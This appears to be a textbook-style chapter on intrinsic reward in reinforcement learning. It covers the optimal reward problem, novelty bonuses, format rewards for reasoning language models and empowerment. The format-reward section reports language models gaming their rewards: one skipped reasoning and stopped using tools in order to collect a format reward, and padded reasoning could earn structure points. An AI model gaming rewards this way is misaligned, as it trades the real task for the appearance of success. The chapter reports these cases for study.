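All of an animal's reward signals, including the one for food, arise in its own brain, so intrinsic and extrinsic reward can't be distinguished by whether they come from inside or outside the animal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide the learner's environment into an external part, the world around the animal, and an internal part, which includes the animal's muscles and the systems that produce all reward.

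We can't distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic reward by where the information behind the signal comes from, because both depend on the environment and on the animal's internal state. Harlow's monkeys needed a puzzle to get the intrinsic reward of solving it, and the extrinsic reward of food depends on how hungry the animal is.

### Learned or built in

The psychologist Clark Hull held that all motivation starts from a few bodily needs, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. Anything that reliably comes before the relief of a need becomes rewarding too, through learning. Psychologists call the built-in rewards primary and the learned ones secondary. In reinforcement learning, the value function plays the role of secondary reward. For example, C in the five-cell world has a high value only because it leads to E.

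Singh and colleagues review evidence against the view that extrinsic rewards are primary and intrinsic rewards secondary, which would mean that monkeys enjoy puzzles only because handling things once led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to other rewards. The chance to explore also keeps its effect without being followed by a primary reward, whereas a secondary reward loses its effect without that pairing. Under some conditions hungry rats explore a new space instead of eating, and rats will even cross an electrified grid to reach one.

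The reward for exploring therefore seems to be as primary as the reward for eating. It presumably evolved because exploring helped animals survive and reproduce, but an individual animal doesn't need to learn this before it starts to explore.

### The optimal reward problem

The remaining proposal is that extrinsic reward serves a task, while intrinsic reward is for activities pursued for their own sake. To test it, we need a measure of success separate from the reward. Singh and colleagues use a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole lifetime. F might be the number of offspring for an animal, and for a program it can be whatever the designer wants to maximise.

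The agent itself learns from a reward function r, which need not resemble F. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward function that leads to the highest average score:

r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all r in R

Here R is the set of reward functions the agent could use, and h is the history of one lifetime in which the agent learns from r. The average covers a range of environments, because a good reward function has to work in all of them. Evolution or the designer searches for r across many lifetimes, while the agent searches for a good policy within a single lifetime.

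R includes the reward function that translates F most directly, such as a reward of 1 for each birth, so the best reward function in R can never score lower than that one. The questions are whether it scores higher and what else it rewards.

### The boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues built a 6-by-6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two of the four corners contain a box, giving six possible arrangements. The boxes don't move during an agent's lifetime. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat.

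A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half open for one step and then fully open. The food escapes unless the agent eats it during the half-open step. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. The agent is satiated for one step after eating and hungry the rest of the time. Its fitness is the number of times it eats.

The agent used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99. Its reward could depend on whether it was hungry and on the state of the two boxes, but not on its location. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions of this form and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments. In one condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food for the first 10,000.

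The best reward function beat the best one based on eating alone in both conditions. These are the rewards it assigned:

| State | Best, food throughout | Best based on eating alone, food throughout | Best, food in second half only | Best based on eating alone, food in second half only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
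| Hungry, one box half open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward functions encourage the agent to open boxes by favouring the half-open state, which occurs only just after a box is opened. When food is available throughout, the reward for this state is 0.1 or 0.2. When food is available only in the second half, the state carries a smaller penalty, −0.01 instead of −0.05, so it is still better than any other state in which the agent is hungry. During the 10,000 steps without food, this second agent learned the way to the boxes by playing with them, so it was ready to eat from them when food appeared.

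The agent also learned to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. The agent that was rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close, which takes ten steps on average, longer than the average walk to the other box. But some reward functions rewarded playing too much, and their agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but often didn't stop to eat.

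Even the rewards based on eating alone include a small penalty for being hungry. Since a lifetime has a fixed length whatever the agent does, this penalty doesn't change the optimal policy. It does change learning. The agent's initial estimates are close to 0, so every action it tries turns out slightly worse than expected, and it moves on to actions it hasn't tried. Without the penalty, agents rewarded for eating did much worse.

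The researchers chose which features the reward could depend on and set the closing probability so that walking between the boxes would be worthwhile. The experiment therefore shows that a reward for play can emerge from selection for eating, but not how often this would happen.

### Why only limited learners benefit

The boxes agent had too little time to learn the best policy. With unlimited time in an unchanging world, a reward only for eating would have been enough for it to learn that policy, but fitness depends on the agent's whole lifetime, including the steps spent learning.

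A second experiment by Singh and colleagues gave the agent a different limitation. A bird looks for a worm at the ends of three corridors in a 3 by 3 grid, and each time it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches the worm's location, and doesn't remember which corridors it has checked. It learns a model of the grid and plans with it, but the model wrongly predicts food where the bird has eaten before. Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate 1.1 worms on average. One that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions that the bird had not taken recently in the same place, and a bird with this reward function ate 408.7.

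Potential-based shaping couldn't have helped here, because it preserves the optimal policy, and the bird got stuck by following the policy that was optimal under its faulty model.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead a simulated bird could plan, from 0 to 9. The bird could see the worm it was trying to reach. A bonus for actions not taken recently helped at intermediate depths, in some cases as much as planning two steps further. At depth 0, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. From depth 8, the bird could plan a path to the worm from anywhere, and the reward for eating alone was optimal.

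The same thing happens in the five-cell world. Every action in N earns 0, so an agent that looks one step ahead and breaks ties at random goes south with probability 0.2 per step. Its expected return from N is 1.8/0.28, or about 6.4. With a bonus of 0.5 for steps that end in C, it goes south at once and then east, and its return, counting only the original reward, is 9. An agent that looks two steps ahead can see the reward in E from N, so it gets a return of 9 without the bonus.

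Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally. An agent without limits would already choose the behaviour with the highest expected score if its reward matched the designer's goal, so a different reward could only leave that behaviour unchanged or make it worse. A learning rule that eventually finds the best policy would not be enough to make an agent unlimited, because the agent would also have to explore as well as possible along the way.

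### A difference of degree

Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates extrinsic from intrinsic reward. Selection for success produces both, and they differ in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to that success. Sex contributes more directly to reproductive success than childhood play does, but both only predict it. Strictly speaking, even the reward for eating is therefore intrinsic.

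This argument works best for animals, which have no designer to define the task. For a program, we can draw a sharper line by calling a reward extrinsic if the designer would count it when judging the agent. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) draw the line this way in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, where extrinsic rewards define the task and intrinsic rewards help the agent learn it. Intrinsic rewards still differ in degree, since some are much closer to the task than others.

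Zheng and colleagues also replaced the exhaustive search over reward functions, using gradient steps instead. A neural network computes the intrinsic reward from the agent's lifetime history so far, and the gradient steps adjust the network to raise the total extrinsic reward over that lifetime. In one test the agent had to find an invisible goal, which stayed in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and then moved. The network learned to reward exploring places where the goal might be. The learned rewards, which specify what to aim for but not how to achieve it, also worked for other kinds of learners and in environments with changed dynamics, where copied policies did poorly.

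### Where rewards come from

Singh and colleagues trace an animal's rewards to evolution. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) object that this only moves the question back a step. Some theories derive reward from the body's need to keep variables such as temperature within safe limits. Evolution set those limits, but evolution can't begin until something already maintains and copies itself. Hamidi and Deacon try to end this regress with pairs of chemical processes that each sustain the conditions for the other.

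On their view, an agent that gets its reward function from an engineer has no standard of success of its own. Rewarding it for curiosity or empowerment doesn't change this, because an engineer chose that objective too. This is a good reason not to read "intrinsic" as "the agent's own", but it doesn't affect the distinction between rewarding a task and rewarding what helps with it, because that distinction is about what a reward is for.

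Hamidi and Deacon also stress that evolution does not simply maximise fitness. Organisms need only be good enough to survive, and they diversify into niches that can't be ranked on a common scale. A single score F is therefore a simplification when evolution is the "designer", although it suits an engineer with a definite measure in mind. Hamidi and Deacon suggest, but don't show, that a process like natural selection may operate among patterns of activity in the brain, and that these patterns could include reward functions. If so, some primary rewards could arise within a lifetime, which would blur the line between built-in and learned reward.

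Philosophers have asked what reward corresponds to in people. In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) points out that in the standard theory, reward is both the signal that updates the agent's estimates and what the agent tries to maximise. Innate signals, such as those triggered by food, suit the first role. But if people also tried to maximise them, science and love would be mere means to pleasant signals, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. Acquired goals, such as the well-being of one's children, suit the second role better, but people presumably acquire them by learning, which already requires something to aim at.

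De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and maximise, much as the image on the retina is evidence about distance. A reward signal produced by a button is then like an optical illusion, which a person can discount once they know its source. Ordinary temporal-difference learning still converges on the correct values if the signals are right on average, but not if they are systematically misleading, as when sweetness stands in for healthy food.

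On this account, nothing is valuable only for its own sake or only as a means, so that way of separating intrinsic from extrinsic reward also fails. But the account does not fit the boxes experiment well if basic value is supposed to track fitness. Opening a box adds nothing to fitness unless the agent then eats, so a reward for opening boxes is misleading evidence about fitness, yet it leads the agent to eat more. De Font-Reaulx can reply that basic value is whatever the mind is built to estimate, which need not be fitness. What people value can then still differ from what evolution selected for.

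### Adding an intrinsic bonus to a task reward

Designers usually add the two kinds of reward together, as

r = r_E + λ r_I

where r_E is the extrinsic reward, r_I is the intrinsic reward and λ is its weight. If the intrinsic reward doesn't fade, the sum can have a different optimal policy from the task. Suppose the agent in the five-cell world gets an intrinsic reward of 1 whenever it enters a different cell. Starting from C, going to E and staying there is worth 10 + λ. Alternating between E and C is worth 5.26 + 10λ, which is more once λ exceeds about 0.53. With λ at 0.6, the agent therefore keeps moving and collects only 5.26 of the possible 10 in task reward.

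*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses a small map to show how a novelty bonus can distract an agent from its task. The goal is at the top, but objects appear in new places along a bottom corridor in every episode, so the corridor stays novel. An agent with the bonus was drawn to the corridor and earned less task reward than an agent without it.

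They propose to maximise the sum only among policies that are already optimal for the task:

maximise J_E+I(π) subject to J_E(π) = max J_E

where J_E is the expected return from the task reward and J_E+I is the return from the sum. In the five-cell example, this rules out alternating for any λ, because its task return is 5.26 instead of 10.

The best task return isn't known in advance, so the method estimates it by training a second policy on the task reward alone. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each learns from the other's. The task reward has weight 1 + α in the sum, where the multiplier α rises when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy and falls when it earns more. This protection is weak if the task-only policy is poor, because the mixed policy can match it and still be far from optimal.

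Chen and colleagues tested the method on 61 Atari games. An agent with an ordinary novelty bonus had a 49% chance of beating one trained on the game score alone. The bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, but hurt performance in James Bond. With the constraint, the chance rose to 65%. In the games where the ordinary bonus had helped, the constrained agent did about as well as the best agents with an unconstrained bonus. With a different kind of intrinsic reward, the gains were less consistent, possibly because the settings no longer suited it.

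### Format rewards in reasoning models

Developers train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. Many also reward correct formatting, such as putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) uses a typical reward of 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for the required format.

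Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward for correctness extrinsic, because it comes from the environment. They call the reward for format intrinsic, because it helps the model to structure its reasoning and to satisfy the checking program. Only the first, they add, is necessary for learning an optimal policy. They treat the two differently in the return:

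R = γᴷ r_correct + r_format

where K is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model spends on reasoning. A long solution lowers the reward for being correct but not the reward for format. On a set of school mathematics problems, this shortened the answers of one model by 22% without lowering its accuracy. When the researchers discounted the whole response instead, accuracy fell slightly, partly because the model sometimes left out tags that the checking program needed.

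In practice, a program outside the model computes both extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, so purpose is a better way to tell them apart than origin. For example, a designer may reward a model for putting its answer in tags. If the tags are only there so that the checker can find the answer, this format reward is intrinsic, because it only helps with the task. If another program has to read the output, correct format is part of the task, and the reward is extrinsic.

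Adding the two rewards can change the best strategy here too. Suppose a model that guesses is right 30% of the time and always gets the format right. If it works through the problem with tools, it makes a format error and earns nothing 30% of the time, but otherwise it is right 60% of the time. If only correctness is rewarded, using tools earns more on average, 0.42 against 0.30. With an extra point for format, guessing earns more, 1.30 against 1.12. *FrameThinker* (2025) reports this problem in a model that answers questions about long videos. Early in training, the model learned to answer without reasoning as a safe way to earn the format reward, and it stopped using the actions that let it examine the video.

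One remedy is to multiply the rewards, so that format earns nothing unless the answer is correct. In the example, this restores the scores of 0.42 and 0.30. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) recommends making the reward depend on correctness in this way when a model starts to exploit a reward with several parts. Sometimes the task itself enforces the format. In *InftyThink+* (2026), the model works in rounds, and a program must read each round's output to set up the next. A format error ends the attempt, so a separate format reward would be largely redundant.

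The evidence on whether to reward format separately is mixed. In *MEM1* (2025), a penalty for wrong tags made an agent learn faster but lowered its final score on a question-answering task from 0.709 to 0.466. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that adding a format reward often worked best in mathematics, but that restrictive rules, such as a limit of 70 characters after the final answer, could make training collapse. The results may differ because an agent working over many turns has more chances to make a format error, and so more reason to avoid trying things. However, a model trained without any format checks in *Think Twice* (2025) skipped the reasoning and gave only its final answer.

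*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search over reward functions for a language model, much like the one in the boxes experiment. Three of the five best reward functions gave points for the structure of the reasoning without checking the answer. One gave 3 points for writing at least three lines, which a model could earn by padding. The trained model wrote about six lines on average, more than it needed to earn those points.

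## Empowerment as control over future observations

In the boxes experiment, a reward for opening boxes was useful because it led the agent to eat more. Empowerment, by contrast, is defined without reference to any task. It measures how much an agent could affect what it will observe, whether or not it ever does so. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They pointed out that people and states strive for money and power, which serve many purposes, and that good players of the board game Othello try to have many moves available. They suggested that an agent that doesn't know what to do should keep its options open.

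Counting an agent's actions doesn't show how many options it has. In N, the agent in the five-cell world has five actions, but four of them leave it where it is. An action may also have several possible results. Klyubin and his co-authors therefore turned to information theory, which measures how much information can be sent over an unreliable line. They treated the agent's actions as the message sent and its later observation as the message received.

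### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain we are about it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

We measure entropy in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among five equally likely cells has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess the result.

The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning one reduces our uncertainty about the other:

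I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once we know X.

Suppose someone sends a 0 or a 1, with equal probability, over a line that flips the digit 10% of the time. The receiver gets 0 and 1 equally often, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Someone who knew the sent digit would still be only 90% sure of the received one, so H(Y | X) is 0.47 bits. The line therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per digit. Flipping 10% of the digits destroys almost half the information because the receiver can't tell which ones are wrong.

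The sender's habits matter too. A sender who always chose 0 would convey nothing. The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry under any distribution of inputs:

C = max I(X; Y), over all p(x)

The capacity of this line is 0.53 bits, which the sender achieves by using both digits equally often.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example that shows why empowerment takes the maximum over action distributions. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses uniformly, its action and the resulting state share only 0.08 bits of information. If it takes the last action half the time, they share 1 bit, which correctly reflects the two states it can reach.

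### The definition

The n-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of the channel from the agent's next n actions to what its sensor reads after them:

𝓔ₙ(s) = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Oₜ₊ₙ | Sₜ = s), over all distributions of action sequences

where O is the observation. The agent commits to the whole sequence at the start, so it can't react to what happens along the way. Only the last observation counts in this version, although one could also include the observations in between.

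In a deterministic world, the action sequence determines the observation, so H(O | A) is 0 and the mutual information equals the entropy of the observation. This entropy is highest when every reachable observation is equally likely. The agent can achieve that by picking one sequence for each reachable observation and choosing among these sequences with equal probability. The n-step empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach in n steps.

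An agent's empowerment doesn't include influence it can't observe. In the companion paper *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv imagine a neurosurgeon who sees that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive any effect of this, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to your empowerment.

### Empowerment in the five-cell world

The agent can be in any of the five cells one step after leaving or staying in C, so its one-step empowerment there is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It can be only in N or C one step after starting in N, which gives 1 bit. The other three dead ends also give 1 bit, including E, because the calculation doesn't include the reward there. An agent that seeks one-step empowerment therefore goes to C.

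With two steps, this preference disappears. From N, the agent can go south and then to any of the five cells, so N also has an empowerment of 2.32 bits.

| Horizon and sensor | C | Each outer cell |
|---|---|---|
| One step, sensor reads the position | 2.32 bits | 1 bit |
| Two steps, sensor reads the position | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| One step, sensor counts open sides | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The last row shows the effect of a poor sensor. The sensor gives only two readings, one for C and one for all the dead ends, and the agent can produce either one from any cell. The designer doesn't have to specify which cell is desirable, but does have to choose the horizon and the sensor, and these choices determine whether the agent prefers any cell.

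Suppose the switch in W no longer affects the reward but still turns on for good when the agent stays in W for one step. The sensor reads both the agent's position and the switch. Over two steps, an agent in W with the switch off can produce seven readings: any of the five cells with the switch off, or W or C with it on. Its empowerment is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. From C with the switch off, it can produce six readings, so its empowerment is 2.58 bits. Once the switch is on, only the position can vary, and empowerment is 2.32 bits in every cell.

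An agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment goes to W, because it could turn on the switch there. Staying at W would turn on the switch and use up that option, so the agent moves back and forth between C and W forever without using the switch.

### Boxes and a maze

Klyubin and his co-authors first computed empowerment on an infinite open grid, where the agent can move to any of four neighbouring cells or stay. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its empowerment is

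𝓔ₙ = log₂(2n² + 2n + 1)

Empowerment is 2.32 bits for one step, 3.70 for two and 5.93 for five. It is the same in every cell, so the agent has no reason to move.

They then put a box in one cell and computed five-step empowerment around it:

| Box | Agent's sensor reads | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | its own position only | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Fixed | its own position and the box's | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
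| Pushable | its own position only | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Pushable | its own position and the box's | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

A fixed box blocks the agent's movement, so empowerment is slightly lower near it. Seeing the box makes no difference, since its position never changes. A pushable box doesn't hinder the agent, so an agent that can't see it has the same empowerment everywhere. But if the agent can see the box, each combination of its own position and the box's is a separate outcome. Empowerment then rises towards the box, and a value of 7.79 bits corresponds to about 221 such combinations, compared with 61 cells on the empty grid. The formula is the same in all four cases, but an agent that maximised empowerment would approach a box it could see and push, and would have a slight reason to keep away from a fixed one.

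Klyubin and colleagues' second experiment used a maze of 10 by 10 cells. One-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in the dead ends to 2.32 bits in the open crossings, just as in the five-cell world. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, so the agent could reach between about 23 and 85 of the 100 cells. They found that ten-step empowerment tended to be higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the other cells, although the two measures matched only roughly. Calculating the average distance requires a map of the whole maze, while ten-step empowerment depends only on what the agent can do within ten steps.

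The two measures would differ more if the maze contained a predator. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, so that empowerment there is zero. An agent that seeks empowerment would then avoid the predator without needing a penalty for being eaten.

*Empowerment*, by Klyubin and colleagues, also considers how an agent could gain empowerment by changing its body rather than moving to a better place. If sensors use up resources, an animal that lives in complete darkness gains nothing from its eyes, and selection for empowerment would remove them. If the animal could produce a flash of light, selection would keep both the eyes and the ability to flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

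### What noise does

Suppose the agent in N chooses between staying and going south, and 10% of the time the opposite happens. This is equivalent to the unreliable line described earlier, so the empowerment at N is 0.53 bits instead of 1.

Noise can reverse an agent's preference. Suppose the floor in C is slippery, so that an action there has its intended result 60% of the time and each of the other four results 10% of the time. The outcome is still spread evenly over five cells, with an entropy of 2.32 bits, but 1.77 bits of uncertainty remain even when the action is known. Empowerment excludes this remaining variety because the agent doesn't control it, so the one-step empowerment of C is only 0.55 bits. If moves from the dead ends are still reliable, an agent that seeks one-step empowerment now prefers a dead end, where its two options give it 1 bit.

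Jung and his co-authors worked through an example with three states and two actions. In the second state, the two actions lead to different places, but the third state is a trap that the agent can't leave. As the horizon grows, more of the action sequences end in the trap. If the agent chose evenly among all sequences, the effective number of outcomes (2 raised to the number of bits) would fall from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps. Calculating empowerment instead puts little or no weight on the redundant sequences, so the effective number stays at 2. In the trap it is always 1, or 0 bits.

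### Measuring control and acting on it

Computing empowerment produces the distribution over action sequences that attains the capacity. This distribution is not the agent's policy. In C it gives each of the five actions a probability of one fifth, and in N it gives south one half and divides the other half among the remaining actions. An agent that sampled its actions this way at every step would wander, spending 38% of its time in C and averaging 1.51 bits of one-step empowerment. An agent that seeks empowerment goes to C and stays there, with 2.32 bits at every step.

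The usual rule for acting is greedy. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest expected empowerment in the next state:

a* = argmax E[𝓔ₙ(s′)], over all actions a

According to *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026), it is standard to use separate distributions for probing and acting. The paper proposes a controller that unifies them.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the two quantities potential and effective empowerment. A hiker on a mountain peak has high potential empowerment because many trails lead down from it. Effective empowerment measures the control the hiker exerts by choosing a trail and walking down it. The agent that always stays in C has the highest potential empowerment in its world, but its effective empowerment is zero, because someone who knows its policy learns nothing from its next position.

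Researchers don't always distinguish between the two. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the information that the agent's actual choices carry "on-policy empowerment", and uses "empowerment maximisation" for training a policy both to approach the capacity and to visit states where the capacity is high. On-policy empowerment is a lower bound on the capacity.

An agent that greedily maximises empowerment can look as if it has a goal. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger at one of four stops and drives to another. Empowerment was higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners. It also rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the taxi, near the destination, because the taxi had more ways to affect its world there. These are the places a taxi driver would want to be. However, the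 values near the destination are high partly because the simulation moves the taxi to the centre after every delivery.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When the transition probabilities are known, the standard way to find a capacity is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the distribution over actions:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all action sequences.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is under these probabilities.
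3. For each sequence a, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a)/p(s′)], which measures how much its outcomes stand out from the average.
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 raised to d(a), rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and return to the second step.

In N, with a horizon of one step, each of the five actions starts with probability 0.2, so the agent ends in C with probability 0.2 and in N with probability 0.8. Only south leads to C, so its factor is 1/0.2 = 5. The factor for each of the other four actions is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Multiplying each action's probability by its factor gives 1 for south and 0.25 for each of the others, which rescale to 0.5 and 0.125. The two outcomes are now equally likely and the information is 1 bit, so the algorithm has finished. One round is always enough in a deterministic world, but the algorithm usually needs more when there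 is noise.

The difficulty is the number of action sequences. With five actions, there are 25 sequences of two steps but almost ten million of ten steps. The number of states can be even larger. If the agent sees a 20-by-20 image of black or white pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, too many for any computer to list.

### Guessing the action from its effect

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the list. Their method trains a neural network, the decoder, to infer the agent's actions from the states before and after them. If the decoder is accurate, the actions must have had distinguishable effects.

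The derivation begins with the second form of the mutual information, where a stands for a whole action sequence:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The first term is easy to estimate, because it depends only on how the agent picks its actions. The second is the uncertainty about the actions that remains after seeing their effect:

H(A | S′, s) = −E[log p(a | s′, s)]

The true probability p(a | s′, s) depends on how the environment works, which the agent doesn't know. The decoder supplies an estimate, q(a | s′, s). On average, no estimate can give the actual actions a higher log-probability than the true distribution does, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is never negative. Therefore

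E[log p(a | s′, s)] ≥ E[log q(a | s′, s)]

and, substituting this into the first equation,

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log q(a | s′, s)]

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound on the mutual information, and equals it when the decoder is perfect. The agent can estimate the bound without a model of the environment by acting, observing what happens and averaging.

In the noisy choice in N, for example, the agent chooses to stay or go south with equal probability, so H(A | s) is 1 bit, and 10% of the time the opposite happens. A decoder that gives the likelier action a probability of 0.9 gives a bound of 0.53 bits, which is the true value. An overconfident decoder that uses 0.99 instead lowers the bound to 0.32 bits, and one that always assigns each action a probability of 0.5 lowers it to 0.

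Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the decoder learns from past experience, as in ordinary supervised learning. In the second, the distribution over action sequences shifts towards those the decoder can identify. Another network learns to predict empowerment directly from the state, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the full calculation in every state.

Mohamed and Rezende compared the method's estimates with exact empowerment values in grid worlds of up to 400 states, using a horizon of five steps and giving the agent only images. In a world of two rooms, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an R² of 0.90. Both were highest at the same state, which is what matters for an agent whose only goal is to reach that state.

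They then tried worlds that were too large for the exact method. In one, an agent in a maze filling with lava built a wall to protect itself. In another, a locked door separated two rooms, and empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, then highest near the door. In a third, an agent learned to escape from a predator that sent it back to a random place whenever it caught the agent.

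A lower bound can still mislead an agent that compares states. Suppose the decoder has been trained extensively in N but not at all in C, where it gives every action a probability of one fifth. The bound is then 1 bit in N and 0 in C, so the agent stays in N, the dead end, and never collects the experience in C that would correct the mistake.

### Worlds without separate cells

Empowerment gives an agent no reason to prefer one state to another when positions vary continuously and nothing is random. Daubt and Redder (2026) explain in *C-STEP* that a noiseless channel between continuous quantities can carry unlimited information. For example, a robot that can stop at any point within a millimetre and has a perfectly precise sensor has infinite empowerment in every state.

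One solution is to add a little noise, which Jung and colleagues interpret as the limited precision of a real sensor or motor. Daubt and Redder instead use the logarithm of the volume of space the robot can reach without a collision.

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, use noise and assume that the agent's pushes are weak. The effect of a push is then roughly proportional to its size, and the capacity has a known formula:

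𝓔 = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), where the σᵢ add up to a fixed budget P

Each ρᵢ measures how strongly the future responds to pushes in one direction, and σᵢ is the share of the budget that goes to that direction. The budget goes first to the directions with the strongest response. Empowerment is therefore high in states where small pushes have large effects later, such as when a pendulum is balanced upright. A controller guided by empowerment kept pendulums upright without any reward for doing so.

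### Larger worlds

For years, agents that sought empowerment worked only in fairly simple environments. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made the approach work in larger ones by replacing fixed action sequences with skills. A skill is a complete policy that can react to what happens. Each skill has a label z, which the decoder now predicts from the state where the skill began and a later state. How well it predicts the label gives a lower bound on empowerment, by the same argument as before.

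A second policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to go where many distinguishable skills are available. In each training episode, the second policy acts first, and then one of the skills takes over. This trains the skills in the places that the second policy reaches, so the decoder is less likely to lack training data from those places.

The researchers tested the method in Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. After a billion steps without reward from the game, the agent reached 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used only intrinsic rewards. It made tools, avoided or killed enemies and, early in training, built a shelter from plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive didn't learn the more complex crafting.

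The designers still had to decide what the agent should control. In Crafter, they counted only the contents of its inventory. If they had included health, the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to lower its own health. In a simulation of a four-legged robot and a ball, the robot went to the middle of the arena when all 42 variables counted, including its joint angles, but went to the ball when only the ball's position counted. When all 42 variables counted, agents trained with either Mohamed and Rezende's method or another earlier method barely moved.

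When several agents share an environment, each agent's actions are noise for the others. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated 125 agents that tended to align with their neighbours, like birds in a flock. Without empowerment, they all ended up moving in the same direction. When each agent also maximised control over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In another test, an elastic cord linked two pendulums. A much stronger pendulum tended to hold itself upright and restrain the weaker one, but two of similar strength could rise together.

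In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove a limited version of the claim that an empowered agent does well when it is later given a task. Suppose the world has finitely many states, and each state gets a random reward with mean 0 and variance equal to the number of states. If the agent learns the rewards and then picks its best skill, its expected reward is at least about half the information that its skills carry, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). For one-step skills in the five-cell world, this guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.80 from C and 0.34 from N. The actual values are 2.60 and 1.26, more than three times the guaranteed minimums.

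A state with more empowerment also isn't always better for later tasks. Ji and colleagues give an example in which a state with two reliable destinations has more empowerment than a state with three less reliable ones, but the state with three offers a higher expected reward. If some states matter more than others, an agent can have great control over things that never affect its reward. In a continuous world, it may have a huge number of distinguishable skills that all end in nearly the same place and so earn almost the same reward.

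### Adding empowerment to a task reward

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, put both objectives into one equation:

V*(s) = max E[α r(s, a) + β log (q(a | s′, s)/π(a | s)) + γV*(s′)], over π and q

The weights α and β set the importance of the task reward and empowerment, respectively. The logarithm compares the probability that the decoder q assigns to the action after seeing its effect with the probability that the policy π gave to choosing it. For the best q, the logarithm's average is the mutual information between the action and the next state. When β is 0, the equation reduces to the ordinary Bellman optimality equation. When α is 0 and β is 1, the agent maximises the discounted sum of this mutual information.

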